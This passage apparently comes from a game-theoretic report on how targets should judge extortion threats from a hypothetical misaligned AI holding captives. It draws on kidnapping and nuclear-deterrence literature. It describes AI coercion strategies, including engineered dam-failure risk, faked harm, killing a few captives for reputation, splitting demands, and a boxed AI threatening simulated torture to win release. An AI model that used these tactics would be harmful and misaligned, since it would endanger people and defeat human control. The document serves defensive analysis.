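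The hostage in the algebra need not be a person. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) treats ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as a form of kidnapping and studies it with models of this kind. Two of Selten's assumptions fit captives of an AI less well. In his model, the family pays only if the hostage comes home, while an AI would probably insist on receiving the computing capacity first. His kidnapper also becomes harmless once the family has paid in full. Iqbal and colleagues suggest adding a constant to the formula so that some chance of killing remains even then, which would better match the situation of a town whose captor stays in control after the deal.

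The model also takes a as given. Selten assumed that the threat had some credibility and worked out the consequences, without deriving that credibility from anything the kidnapper wants. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that a kidnapper who thinks the family can pay but refuses might lash out. Unless an AI has something like a temper, a needs another source.

### When release is riskier than killing

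Iqbal and colleagues change only the chance of capture in the game, making it q₀ if the kidnapper releases the hostage and q₁ if he kills. The kidnapper would still never rationally choose to kill when killing makes capture more likely, as it would if the police put more effort into murder cases, but he may when release makes capture more likely.

In a made-up example, a freed hostage could identify the kidnapper, so q₀ is 0.5 and q₁ is 0.1. X is 80, Y is 5, Z is 100, and the family offers 20. Release is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 80 = −30 to the kidnapper, and killing is worth −0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −14.5, so he kills the hostage. An offer above 51 would change his mind, but only because he has to release the hostage to collect it. Money paid in advance would give him no reason to spare the hostage.

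An AI could be in the same position if it held engineers who know how to shut it down. The target should refuse to meet its demands until the AI returns them.

A government can also try to change the two probabilities. If it would hunt down and destroy the AI just as thoroughly whether the townspeople lived or died, it has no further punishment to threaten for killing them. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found a pattern of this kind in Italian kidnappings between 1960 and 2012. When Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, which shrank the additional penalty for murder, a larger share of kidnappings ended in death. The trend reversed after Italy introduced heavier penalties for killing a hostage. Other things about Italian crime also changed over those fifty years, and an AI may not fear anything the way kidnappers fear prison. But the advice to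 keep some punishment in reserve assumes only that the captor prefers less damage to more.

In the formula for the best demand, raising q₀ increases the ransom, as raising q did. Raising q₁ reduces it only if the family minds the death less once the killer is in prison. The better reason to raise q₁ is that it keeps release more attractive to the kidnapper than killing.

### Where an AI's uncontrolled risk could come from

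The simplest source of such risk is malfunction. An AI running an old water plant with few spare parts might poison the town without meaning to. The risk is greater if someone is fighting the AI. Schelling thought that a limited war frightens governments partly because it can turn into a general war that nobody chose. A government that bombed the AI's substations would create the same kind of risk, because neither side could be sure that the hospital's power would survive the next raid. The target can judge the risk of malfunction from the plant's record before the threat. A claim that the plant may fail is much more credible if it had ten unexplained failures last year than if it had none until the AI wanted something.

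Risk could also come from an AI's subordinate systems. Schelling observed that governments can't fully predict their own decisions in a crisis, because participants have different values and estimates, some act on delegated authority, and much depends on who happens to be present. Although a single program with one set of goals has few of these weaknesses, an AI that works through thousands of agents might have several of them if some agents are out of contact and have local control of valves and switches.

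Such subordinates can undermine a bargain, as they did after the French siege of Fort William Henry in 1757, which Pauly and McDermott describe in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). The French general, Montcalm, warned the British garrison that once his guns opened fire he might be unable to restrain his indigenous allies. The British held out for another week and then surrendered on a promise of safe passage. The allies, who had come hundreds of miles for plunder and thought the terms cheated them of it, attacked the retreating column and killed dozens of people. Montcalm's lack of control over his allies made his warning true, but it also made his promise unreliable. If an AI says that its agents may act without orders, the target should raise c along with r.

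A randomising process avoids that difficulty, at least in principle. The AI could connect the dam to a physical source of random numbers and arrange for the connection to break if the target complies. It would then be unable to stop the harm after a refusal but could still guarantee safety after compliance. The target would have to be satisfied that the numbers were random, that the stated 2% was the true probability, and that the AI had no hidden way to intervene. Every automated commitment faces this last problem. Using a source of numbers outside the AI's control, such as a public lottery, would help only with the first two.

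The target may also be **uncertain about the AI's goals**. This raises r without any machinery, but it is a different kind of chance, since the AI may know what it will do. Schelling advised against relying on such uncertainty. He thought it could make sense to keep an opponent guessing about events but not about one's motives, because the opponent would probably guess that the threatener preferred to back down. He was writing about governments whose preferences were fairly familiar. A misaligned AI's preferences could be much harder to guess, so doubts about them might strengthen a threat more than he allowed.

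Suppose the target thinks there is a 65% chance that the AI is purely calculating and would back down, a 25% chance that it is vengeful and would punish refusals for their own sake, and a 10% chance that it intends to kill the captives whatever happens. Then r is 0.35 and c is 0.10. The difference of 0.25 is enough to justify complying when D/W is 0.20. It comes entirely from the chance that the AI is vengeful, because the chance that it will kill regardless adds equally to r and c.

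One refusal can resolve uncertainty of this kind. If the target refuses and nothing happens, it can rule out both of the violent possibilities, and r for the next threat falls to zero. With a genuine 25% lottery, r stays at 25%. So a target that has already refused once without harm has good reason to ask whether the threat was uncertain in this way or a genuine lottery.

### Whether a capable AI can plead loss of control

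An AI's claim that it might harm its captives by accident is hard to reconcile with the skill it would need to hold them. Suppose it has taken over a town's electricity, water and food from the people who used to run them, and has kept the inhabitants alive since, but now says it might not be able to keep a dam shut. A more capable AI can foresee and repair more faults and supervise its agents more closely, so its claim that it might fail by accident deserves less weight.

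Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he was out of control and might use nuclear weapons in anger, and he sent nuclear-armed bombers towards Soviet airspace to support the threat. Pauly and McDermott report that it didn't work. Nguyen Co Thach, a North Vietnamese official, later said that his side had watched American troops leaving in stages and concluded that Nixon had less and less force to threaten them with. They judged Nixon by what he was doing elsewhere, and a target can judge an AI the same way. If the AI says it can barely operate the water plant while it is building data centres on schedule, the target should assume that it could fix the plant.

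Pauly and McDermott also raise a second problem with the plea. A target that believes the other side is truly beyond control has no reason to give in, because it can't expect compliance to end the danger. The AI therefore has to seem able to prevent the harm if the target complies but unable to prevent it if the target refuses. An AI that says only that its water plant is falling apart hasn't made a threat, because handing over computing capacity wouldn't repair the plant.

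But the AI needs only to be unable to stop the harm once a chance event has triggered it; it doesn't need to claim that it can't end the risk. A capable AI might arrange this quite easily. It could hold the reservoir so high that a storm would overtop the dam before any gate could lower the water. It could lower the level over a few days if the target complied, so its promise to end the risk would be believable too. The target may still doubt that the AI would keep the water high after a refusal, but the AI would lose far less by doing that than by killing everyone. If the dam has a 2% chance of failing each day and the AI would lose 35 if it failed, another day carries an expected loss of 0.7. If the demand is worth 20 to the AI, the extra day is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the target giving in by more than 3.5 percentage points.

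The more capable an AI is, the less credible it is when it claims that harm might happen by accident, and the more credible it is when it threatens to create a risk deliberately. A target told "I may not be able to stop this" should find out whether the AI could end the danger today. If it could, the target should estimate how many more days the AI would choose to let the danger continue.

The uncontrolled risk the target has to believe in also depends on the size of the demand. If D is 20 and W is 100, complying has to remove at least a 20% chance of disaster, and few well-run systems fail that often. If D is 1, removing a 1% chance is enough, and a capable AI quite plausibly retains a 1% chance of losing control of something. This sort of threat is therefore easiest to believe when the demand is small and the threatened population is large.

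### Harm that falls on the captives alone

Schelling's climber and driver share the physical danger they create. In the nuclear cases he had in mind, the side that created the risk would also die in the war. An AI that holds the reservoir high is more like someone steering the hitchhiker's car by remote control. If the dam failed, the AI wouldn't drown, though it would lose its leverage and might suffer retaliation.

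This makes the risk easier to create. A government would think very hard before accepting a 2% daily chance of its own destruction, while an AI that stood to lose 35 might accept a 2% chance every day for weeks, or even a 10% chance. But running the risk is weak evidence of how far the AI would go, as is any step in which it gives up little.

A government also can't compete with the AI the way two nuclear states can, with each raising the risk to see who backs down first, because any danger it adds would fall on the people it is trying to save. It might instead announce that it will attack the AI's data centres if the dam fails for any reason, including an accident. The AI would then share the risk and gain nothing by calling the flood an accident. If the AI is making its demands of the captives themselves, they have no such option and bear all the risk.

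Barash (2020), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, objects that Schelling's device really does leave the disaster to chance. The objection is stronger for captives, since the party taking the gamble isn't the one who dies. Refusing a single threat that carries a 5% risk may well be right, but if the AI makes fourteen such threats and the target refuses them all, the captives will more likely than not be dead by the end. Even a target that correctly judges that the AI would rather not kill the captives therefore has to allow for their deaths.

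### When an accident still leaves a choice

Pauly and McDermott's main objection to Schelling is that after an accident in a nuclear crisis, such as a pilot straying over a border or a missile going off by mistake, leaders still have to decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons. They propose replacing Schelling's smooth slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on a lower ledge, perhaps hurt, and can then choose whether to climb back up, and jumping into the abyss is as irrational from there as from the top.

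Powell argued, as Pauly and McDermott report, that a threat left to chance depends on somebody eventually doing something irrational, and that if nobody plausibly would, nothing has been left to chance. Pauly and McDermott answer that people plausibly would, and that the chance lies in the leader's choice itself. Leaders under stress want revenge, overestimate how much they control and misread their opponents. They also differ in how well they manage their feelings, and each side knows this about the other.

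They limit the argument to nuclear crises between human leaders, and it's doubtful how much of it applies to a misaligned AI. Nobody knows whether such an AI would have anything that worked like anger under pressure. If it didn't, Powell's criticism would apply fully wherever the harm required another decision. A target facing an AI that had always calculated coolly should expect it to do the same in the next crisis.

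Harm to captives, though, often requires no further decision. When a dam bursts above a town, the people below die whatever anyone decides afterwards, whereas an accidental missile launch becomes a nuclear war only if someone retaliates. Schelling's smooth slope therefore describes these cases better, and his argument is stronger here than in the nuclear setting he designed it for.

Other harms to captives leave the AI time to prevent them after the accident. If the water plant breaks down and people start to die of thirst on the fourth day, the AI has three days to repair it, send in tankers or let human engineers through. The threat of risk has then become an ordinary threat again, which the AI would carry out by choosing to do nothing. The target should therefore ask how long the harm would take after the accident and what the AI could do in the meantime. If the AI would have several days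 and could do a good deal, most of the supposed chance is under its control, and r again depends on what it would lose by letting the captives die.

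## Checking that the captives exist and that the harm could be seen

The estimates of r and c so far are based on the assumptions that the townspeople are alive and held by the AI, that the AI can do what it threatens, that it would know whether the target had complied, and that people outside would find out if it harmed anyone. An AI could lie about most of this, and a target that can't check should adjust its estimates according to which fact it doubts.

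### What each doubt does to the threat

If the captives don't exist or are already dead, refusing can't hurt them and complying can't save them. Let e be the chance that they exist and are alive. Both r and c shrink by that factor, so giving in is the cheaper course when

e × (r − c) × W > D.

In the example where r was 0.30, c was 0.05, W was 100 and D was 20, giving in reduced the expected loss by 25. Giving in is now worthwhile only if e is above 0.8, so a target that thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance of a hoax should refuse.

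Doubt about the AI's ability to do the harm has the same effect. If the target is 90% sure that the people are alive and 85% sure that the AI can hurt them, the reduction falls from 25 to about 19, and the target should again refuse. The target should ask whether the AI can do the particular harm it threatens, since it might control the town's pumps but not the gates of the dam. Human captors exaggerate too. *Contrasting Dynamics of Crisis Negotiations* (Dolnik, 2003) describes a man who seized hostages at the Israeli consulate in Johannesburg in 1975 and spoke to the police in several voices and accents to make them think he had many accomplices.

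The AI also has to be able to tell compliance from refusal. If it can't, it will treat the captives the same way whatever the target does, which makes r equal to c and leaves nothing to gain by complying. Suppose it mistakes compliance for refusal with probability m, and refusal for compliance with probability n. The gap between r and c then shrinks to

(1 − m − n) × (r − c).

With both error rates at 10%, the reduction of 25 becomes 20, which only just matches the loss from meeting the demand. An AI can confirm that it has received computing capacity by running programs on it, but it would find it much harder to confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a plan for shutting it down. Faure (2015), in *Negotiating Hostages with Terrorists*, notes that authorities might pay captors in counterfeit money or hand over equipment that doesn't work. A captor who expects such tricks may distrust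 even honest compliance, so a target that means to comply should make its compliance easy to check.

### Harm that nobody sees

Whether anyone would learn of the harm matters most when the AI would lose something by carrying it out. In the cost test, the AI injured the townspeople only for its reputation. Harm that nobody hears about does nothing for an AI's reputation, so an AI that cares only about leverage could skip it.

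Injuring the town cost the AI 15. Say 8 of this is retaliation, which also follows only if people find out, and the AI loses the other 7 regardless. Let v be the chance that outsiders learn of the injury and R be what the reputation would then be worth. The AI injures the town if

v × (R − 8) > 7.

As before, the target thinks that R could be anything from 10 to 30.

| Chance that outsiders learn of the injury | The AI goes ahead if R is above | r for the injury |
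|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 18 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 22 | 0.40 |
| 35% | 28 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 36 | 0 |

With W at 50 for the injuries, D at 20 and c at 0.15, giving in reduces the expected loss by 22.5 when the chance of discovery is 70%, and by 12.5 when it is 50%. The target should comply at 70% and refuse at 50%.

Secrecy weakens the assurance too, because a broken promise would also go unnoticed. If nobody could ever find out anything, r would equal c.

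The AI could also fake the harm. Dolnik describes the 1975 takeover of the Saudi embassy in Paris, during which a hostage-taker claiming to be a doctor radioed for an ambulance, saying that a hostage had been shot in the leg. The bluff put pressure on the authorities without causing the public anger that a real shooting would have. In the numbers above, if R is 20 and discovery is certain, really injuring the town is worth 12 − 7 = 5 to the AI, while a fake with an even chance of convincing people is worth 6. The AI would therefore prefer the fake, unless it would lose more than 2 by being exposed as a bluffer.

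If a target is good at spotting fakes, the AI can gain a reputation only through real harm, which gives it more reason to cause it after a refusal. Better monitoring also makes the assurance more trustworthy, because it would expose a broken promise. A government that plans to refuse therefore shouldn't rely on monitoring alone. It could also announce heavier retaliation for any harm the monitoring detects. If retaliation reduced the AI's payoff by 14 instead of 8, the real injury would leave it 1 worse off even if discovery were certain.

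None of this applies to an AI that wants the harm for its own sake, because it doesn't need an audience. It also doesn't apply to an AI that has bound itself to carry out the threat, for example by connecting the dam to a device it can't stop. The target then has to check the mechanism instead. When the captives are the target, they will usually notice harm done to them, although engineers whose families live in another town may have to rely on the AI's account of what is happening there.

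### Proof of life in human kidnappings

In a kidnapping, unlike a siege, police usually don't know where the hostage is, so they ask for proof of life, which is evidence that the kidnappers hold the hostage and that the hostage is alive. Dolnik lists the usual forms: a conversation with the hostage, a recording of the hostage reading from that morning's newspaper, a photograph of the hostage with the newspaper in view, or answers that only the hostage would know, such as a childhood friend's nickname. Kidnappers also have a reason to cooperate, because proof stops another group from collecting the ransom.

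Proof of life is evidence that the captive exists and was alive when the captor made it. It is much weaker evidence of what the captor will do next, though Matthew Fields, a former hostage negotiator with London's Metropolitan Police, looked for signs of that too. He reported in City Security Magazine on 51 proof-of-life videos showing 62 hostages kidnapped by terrorist groups between 2003 and 2017. Captors murdered at least one hostage in half of the videos. They killed every hostage who appeared kneeling and pleading and every one in an orange jumpsuit. They set a deadline in a fifth of the sample and killed every hostage in those cases. Where armed and masked men appeared, 74% of the cases ended in death.

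Fields describes some of these relationships as causal, which the data can't establish. The sample is small, and the features tend to appear together and vary with the group that made the video, so the jumpsuit may show only which group held the hostage. He also suggests that longer captivity makes release more likely, because the longest cases, in Afghanistan and Mali, included no known deaths. But hostages who are killed early can't be among the longest cases, and some of those in Mali were still captive when he wrote.

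These signs would probably not carry over to an AI, which could choose how to stage a video and could have read the same study. Another of his suggestions might carry over. He thinks a demand that the other side could realistically meet probably signals an intention to release the captives, while an impossible one may serve as an excuse to kill them. If an AI demands something the target can't deliver, the target should consider whether the AI wants a deal at all.

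### Hoaxes after the metal detectors

A target can take precautions that make later lies about the ability to do harm less believable. Airports in the United States and elsewhere introduced metal detectors in January 1973, after which anyone who claimed to have a gun on board also had to explain how it got there. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied the effects using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They found that aircraft hijackings fell. Threats and hoaxes also fell, which they attributed to the threats having become less credible.

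The number of hoaxes is only indirect evidence about belief, since callers might have given up for other reasons. Still, the explanation is plausible and doesn't depend on the threatener being human. If engineers fitted the dam with a mechanical lock that only a person on site could open, an AI could no longer flood the town or bluff about it.

The AI might then threaten something else, so a lock on the dam is useful only until the AI finds a threat that the lock doesn't rule out. Enders and Sandler found that kidnappings, sieges and assassinations increased after metal detectors were installed in airports. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, later found that attacks shifted to new targets and methods in some cases, while in others the benefits of the detectors spread. Hijackers also found ways round the detectors. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023),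 in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, describe plastic guns and, in the early 1980s, bottles of supposedly flammable liquid. Hijackers threatened to pour the liquid over themselves and others and set it alight, and few passengers would have wanted to test whether it burned.

### Faked photographs, voices and conversations

For at least two decades, criminals have demanded ransoms for people they never kidnapped, according to the FBI's account in ThreatRoundup's *Your Relative’s Voice, Their Number, and a Fake Kidnapping* (2026), but their tools have improved. The FBI's December 2025 alert, *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping*, describes criminals who alter photographs from social media and send them to relatives with a ransom demand. Close inspection may reveal a missing scar or tattoo, or a body with the wrong proportions, so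 some criminals use messages that disappear before anyone can look closely. The FBI advises families to save the images, agree on a code word, and try to reach the person before considering payment.

Even a poor fake can work. In *Fake photos, real fear*, FBI agent Matt Horton told Action News Jax that with enough fear and pressure, the image only has to be good enough for the family to believe it. A rival AI might not panic as a parent would, but a short deadline could still leave it too little time for a proper check.

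Fakes also make proof of life harder to check when someone really is missing. After 84-year-old Nancy Guthrie disappeared from her Arizona home in early 2026, the police received several ransom notes from people who claimed to have her, and her children asked for proof that she was alive. In KIOS's *How the use of AI and 'deepfakes' plays a role* (2026), Joseph Lestrange, who worked in law enforcement for 32 years, explains that a photograph with the day's newspaper or a telephone call used to be enough proof. He says forensic laboratories can still detect fakes very effectively, but they need time, and local police may not have the same tools.

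A live conversation is no longer a safe alternative. BGR's *The FBI Says This Terrifying Photo Scam Could Target Anyone* recounts how a mother in St. Louis wired thousands of dollars after a call in a voice she was certain was her daughter's. An employee in Hong Kong sent millions to a criminal after an AI-generated video call that appeared to show company managers. According to ThreatRoundup, the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation warned in November 2026 that callers can imitate numbers already saved in the victim's phone, so the displayed number proves little either. Calling the relative back on a known number still stops most of these criminals, but it wouldn't stop an AI that ran the town's telephone network, because the AI could answer the call itself.

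Private questions and code words are stronger evidence, but they have a similar weakness. An AI with years of a captive's messages may be able to answer a question about a childhood nickname. A code word that the family never wrote down would show that the AI had access to the captive at some point, but the AI could have killed the captive after learning it.

This also makes it harder for an AI with real captives to be believed, because the target may dismiss genuine photographs as fake. Some human kidnappers have turned to proof that is harder to dismiss. In 1973, the kidnappers of a young member of the Getty family sent his right ear to a newspaper in Rome. A target that rejects every image should therefore suggest a harmless way for the AI to prove its claim.

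### Evidence that is harder to fake

The evidence that survives has to reach the target by some route that the AI doesn't control.

| What the target needs to know | What someone could fake | What still helps |
|---|---|---|
| The captives are alive | Photographs, recordings, live calls | Captives who walk out; a visitor who returns and reports in person |
| The AI can harm them | Footage of a control room, meter readings | Inspection of the pumps and gates; a harmless test at a time the target picks |
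| The AI would know whether the target complied | Receipts and messages from the target | Payment in something the AI can use and test |
| Outsiders would learn of the harm | Footage of injured people, or of healthy ones | Sensors outside the AI's reach; repeated visits |

The authorities used independent sensors during the siege of the Japanese ambassador's residence in Lima, which began in 1996. Faure recounts that they smuggled in microphones hidden in wooden chess pieces and used lasers to listen to conversations, so they heard the sound directly rather than through the captors. For the town, the equivalent might be a satellite that measures heat and light, or a water gauge downstream that transmits over its own radio. Any sensor on the town's network is suspect, because the AI could alter its readings. Even a good sensor may be better at revealing a disaster than at proving that people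 are alive, because unheated houses in January mean that people are probably dying, but heated houses could be empty.

An inspector who visits in person can establish more by counting people, looking at the pumps and asking to see particular residents. If the target picks 30 names at random from a town of 3,000 and the inspector finds all 30 alive, most of the town is probably alive too. If a tenth of the residents had died, the chance of finding all 30 alive would be only about 4%. The target must choose the names, and the inspector must return to report in person, because the AI could imitate the inspector's voice over the telephone. The AI could also keep the inspector as another captive.

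An intermediary whom both sides trust might reduce that danger, though each side would have to wonder whom the intermediary worked for. Faure describes how Colombian military intelligence infiltrated the FARC, a guerrilla movement, and persuaded the commanders holding fifteen captives to accept a faked order from headquarters. The guerrillas put the captives on a helicopter that flew them to freedom. An AI that relied on scattered subordinate agents could be tricked in a similar way, so it might refuse visitors even if its captives were real.

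If the AI refuses to provide proof even though it would lose little by doing so, that is evidence that the captives may not be alive. Releasing one captive in 3,000 would lose the AI only about 0.01 out of the 30 it stands to gain from their future use. Suppose the target is 90% sure that the captives are alive and asks for one release. It thinks an AI with living captives would agree four times in five, and an AI without them couldn't. If the AI refuses, the chance that the captives are alive drops to about 64%. In the example where giving in initially reduced the expected loss by 25, it would now reduce it by only 16, so the target should refuse if meeting the demand would lose it 20.

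### Simulated captives

The hardest claim to check is that the AI is holding simulated people, meaning minds that run as programs on its hardware. In a thought experiment from 2010, an AI confined to a computer threatens, through a text screen, to create millions of conscious copies of its keeper and torture them unless he releases it. It adds that the copies will share his recent experiences exactly, and asks how he can be sure he isn't one of them. A transcript of a copy begging for mercy would prove nothing, because the AI could write one without simulating anybody. Even an inspector who read the program would need a way to tell whether it was conscious. The torture would leave no bodies, and the AI could finish it before the keeper had read the message, or never start. An AI that wanted only leverage would have no reason to use computing power on torture, so r should be very low unless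 the AI wants the suffering or has bound itself to cause it.

The target can at least check whether the AI could simulate the captives it describes. An AI that knows its keeper only through a text screen probably lacks the information to copy him, and its hardware and electricity supply limit how many minds it could run. Those limits matter because an AI can raise the apparent W just by claiming more captives. The keeper can also switch the machine off, which would prevent any torture that hadn't happened yet. A rival AI threatened from a distant data centre couldn't do that, and its only evidence might be the building's electricity use. This could rule out a billion simulated people, but it couldn't distinguish a thousand of them from another program using the same power.

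## Weighing the AI's reputation across repeated threats

The earlier examples assumed that injuring the townspeople after a refusal added 20 to the AI's reputation, which is why the AI did it. To estimate the actual gain, a target needs to know how many others the AI expects to threaten later, what each of them could give it, and how much more likely they would be to comply after seeing the harm.

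Suppose the AI loses 10 units of value by carrying out a threat and gains 5 each time a later target complies. Each later target currently has a 40% chance of complying, which rises to 55% if the AI carries out the threat and falls to 30% if it backs down. Carrying out the threat rather than backing down therefore raises the chance by 25 percentage points, which is worth 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 units per later target. The AI needs eight later targets to recover the 10 units, and with sixteen its reputation would be worth 20.

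An impatient AI needs more targets to make the harm worthwhile. If it values each successive target at a fraction δ of the one before, even an endless series of targets is enough only when δ is at least 8/9. Doubt about whether there will be another round has the same effect, so an otherwise perfectly patient AI would have to think, after every round, that another was at least 89% likely.

Harming captives can also drive away partners. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible but others less willing to cooperate. It tentatively suggests that the overall effect is bad for the threatener in most cases. If the AI also loses 0.25 in trade with each later target, it needs ten later targets instead of eight. An AI with no trading partners loses nothing this way.

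### The chain-store paradox

This arithmetic depends on later targets learning something from the harm. Selten, who devised the kidnapping game, showed that perfectly informed targets would learn nothing. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) restates his example, in which a chain store faces one possible competitor after another. Whenever one enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest.

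A target that refuses the AI is like a competitor that enters, and harming the captives is like starting the price war. Suppose the AI will threaten ten targets, and everyone knows this and knows that punishing a refusal leaves the AI worse off than backing down. The tenth target refuses because the AI has no later targets to intimidate and will back down. The ninth target can work this out. The tenth will refuse whatever the AI does to the captives in the ninth threat, so harming them would gain the AI nothing, and the ninth refuses too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier target, so all ten refuse and the AI never carries out a threat.

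The conclusion is hard to accept. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) note in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that a target reasoning this way would still expect the AI to back down, even after watching it punish every earlier refusal.

### How a small doubt restores the threat

Kreps and Wilson and, separately, Milgrom and Roberts solved the paradox by assuming that the targets are slightly unsure what kind of threatener they face. In Kreps and Wilson's version, the targets think there is a small chance, p, that the threatener likes punishing. In Milgrom and Roberts's version, they suspect that it may follow a fixed rule, such as always punishing. An AI that dislikes punishing then has a reason to imitate one that likes it, because backing down even once would reveal its dislike.

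Kreps and Wilson found that with n targets left, counting the present one, the target should comply if

p > bⁿ.

Here b is the chance of harm at which a target is indifferent between refusing and complying. If the target fully trusts the AI's assurance, b equals D/W in the decision rule.

The threshold comes from working backwards again. In the last round, only an AI that likes punishing would harm the captives, so the last target complies if p is above b. Now suppose two targets remain and p is below b. An AI only pretending to like punishing gains from harming the captives only if the last target might then comply, which requires the harm to raise p to b. By Bayes' rule, harm raises p to p divided by the total chance of harm, so that total chance must be p/b. The present target complies if p/b is above b, that is, if p is above b². Each additional target multiplies the threshold by b again.

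| Targets left | Smallest p that makes the target comply, if b = 0.5 | If b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 25 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 125 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 10 million |

With ten targets left and b at 0.5, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the threatening AI likes punishing is enough reason for a target to comply. The rival AI that would lose 20 by complying and 100 if the town were harmed has a b of 0.2. At the first of ten threats, it should comply unless it is almost certain that the threatening AI doesn't like punishing.

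If the doubt is larger, with b at 0.5 and p at 10%, the first seven targets comply. The AI would certainly punish a refusal by any of the first six, even if it hated doing so, and r for the seventh is 80%. The eighth target refuses because its r is only 40%. If the AI punishes that refusal, p rises to 25% and the ninth target might comply or refuse. If the AI backs down, the last two targets refuse.

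Nobody observes the AI harming captives in the first seven rounds. An AI with a long record of successful threats may therefore never have had to carry one out, and the record shows only that the earlier targets gave in.

The formula assumes that the threatener gains more from one concession than it loses by punishing, but in the arithmetic at the start of this section it gained only half as much. Kreps and Wilson report that the same pattern appears in such cases if there are enough rounds, though play near the end is more complicated. The threatener must also be patient enough. If a is the value of a concession divided by the loss from punishing, a threatener that values the next round at less than 1/(a + 1) of the present one backs down at the first refusal. With a concession worth 5 and a loss of 10, that fraction is two thirds. It is lower than 8/9 because here one punishment can make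 every later target comply, instead of raising each one's chance of complying by only 0.25.

Targets' doubts about what other targets know can be enough to make a threat credible. If inspectors prove to one government that the AI gets nothing out of punishing, the AI might still harm the captives to impress other targets that haven't seen the proof, or may not have. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that the threat stops being credible only if everyone knows the threatener's motives, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. The inspectors would therefore do more good by publishing their proof than by showing it to each government in private.

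Kreps and Wilson concede that they made reputation powerful partly by making it fragile, since one act of backing down destroys it for good. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and game theory provides no way to choose it. So we can't conclude from the model that r is 100% in the early rounds of a real series. But the model does undermine the argument that an AI will back down merely because it would lose more than it gained that day by punishing. Few targets could put the chance that an unfamiliar AI likes punishing, or follows a rule of punishing, below one in a million.

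### Sacrificing a few captives to be believed about the rest

Killing three of the town's 3,000 inhabitants loses the AI only 0.03 in future use. Even if retaliation and effort add 1 to that, a single later target worth 1.25 makes up for the total loss. The AI could therefore keep killing a few people at a time almost to the end of the series, long after threats that would lose it 10 to carry out had stopped being worthwhile.

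Some human captors already behave this way. In *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Good Authority, 2016), political economist Anja Shortland writes that terrorists often torture or kill citizens of countries that refuse to negotiate, to raise the pressure in parallel negotiations over other hostages.

A round needs a demand as well as a captive, but an AI can create more rounds by dividing its demand. Kreps and Wilson found that when the same players meet more often for smaller stakes, the outcome depends on how many chances to look tough remain, not on the size of each stake. If the AI demands a fifth of the rival's computing capacity at once and threatens the whole town, the rival should comply only if p is above one in five. The AI could instead make ten demands, each for a tenth of that amount and backed by a tenth of the harm. D/W is still 0.2 in every round, but the threshold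 for the first demand drops to about one in ten million. A rival that would have refused the large demand may therefore concede most of it in pieces.

In the model, the AI can threaten ten targets once each or one target ten times with the same result, so long as the AI knows what the target has to lose. If it doesn't, the target also has a reputation to protect, and refusing may persuade the AI that further threats are useless. Kreps and Wilson show that this turns into a game of chicken, in which each side has a small chance of giving in each round. Most of the harm from the delay would fall on the captives, whereas in a price war the two firms bear the losses themselves.

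Every round in these models has the same stakes, but an AI may want to use small killings to support a much larger threat. Killing three people lowers its payoff by only about 1. Like a blackout that lowers its payoff only slightly, this is weak evidence that it would kill everyone when doing so would lower its payoff by 40.

### When the series ends

The value of the AI's reputation depends on the threats it has yet to make, so a target should ask what would end them. The AI might run out of captives, get everything it wants, or defeat or disarm its last rival. In each case, it would no longer have anyone to influence with its reputation.

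The value of r depends on how many more rounds the AI expects. If the AI expects to need more land next year, it has a reason to punish a refusal today, even if the government believes that the AI has nearly finished building its data centres and will soon have nothing left to demand. The government therefore needs evidence of the AI's plans, such as whether it is still ordering equipment or preparing new sites.

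The last round of Selten's game is fixed in advance, but a demand for the target's last defences ends the series only if the target complies. If the target refuses, it remains a rival, and the AI still has a reason to show that refusing is dangerous. If the target complies, the AI no longer needs anyone to trust its promises. In the earlier threat of injury, complying reduced the expected loss from harm by 30, which was more than the 20 lost by meeting the demand. If the demand would leave the AI without rivals, and c, the probability of harm after compliance, therefore rises from 0.15 to 0.50, complying reduces the expected loss by only 12.5. That is less than the 20 lost by meeting the demand, so the target should refuse.

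### Whose reputation it is

All of these calculations assume that later targets are dealing with the same threatener. A kidnapper keeps the same body, but an AI might run as many copies, and its developers or the AI itself might alter it. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the trained model from the agent built with it and from each running instance of that agent. The same agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once, and retraining changes the model. An attacker can also change an agent's instructions without changing the model.

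The instance that harms the captives faces the consequences, while its copies may collect the later concessions. It has a reason to do this for them only if it shares their goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that a cluster of copies may have identical goals, competing goals or a mixture. Writing about legal liability, they argue that a penalty that falls on one AI won't deter another that did the wrong. The same reasoning applies to reputation. A thousand copies with one shared goal are effectively a single threatener with a long future. An instance that cares only about a task due on Friday gains nothing from its reputation after Friday, even if its copies run for years.

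Later targets have to decide how much one system's conduct reveals about another's. If a copy harmed captives because of something its training produced, an identical copy would probably do the same, but if it acted on particular instructions, a copy with other instructions might not. A retrained successor is harder to judge because retraining may have changed the relevant goals. If later targets think there is only a 50% chance that the record applies to the system threatening them, the difference the harm makes falls from 0.25 to about 0.125, and the AI needs sixteen later targets instead of eight.

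Control of resources can help a target judge whether a successor shares the old AI's aims. Arbel and his co-authors expect AIs that depend on shared resources to hand control only to others with the same goals, because a successor with different goals could take the resources for itself. If they are right, a successor that inherits the AI's data centres probably shares its aims, and the old record deserves more weight than it would for an unrelated system built from the same model.

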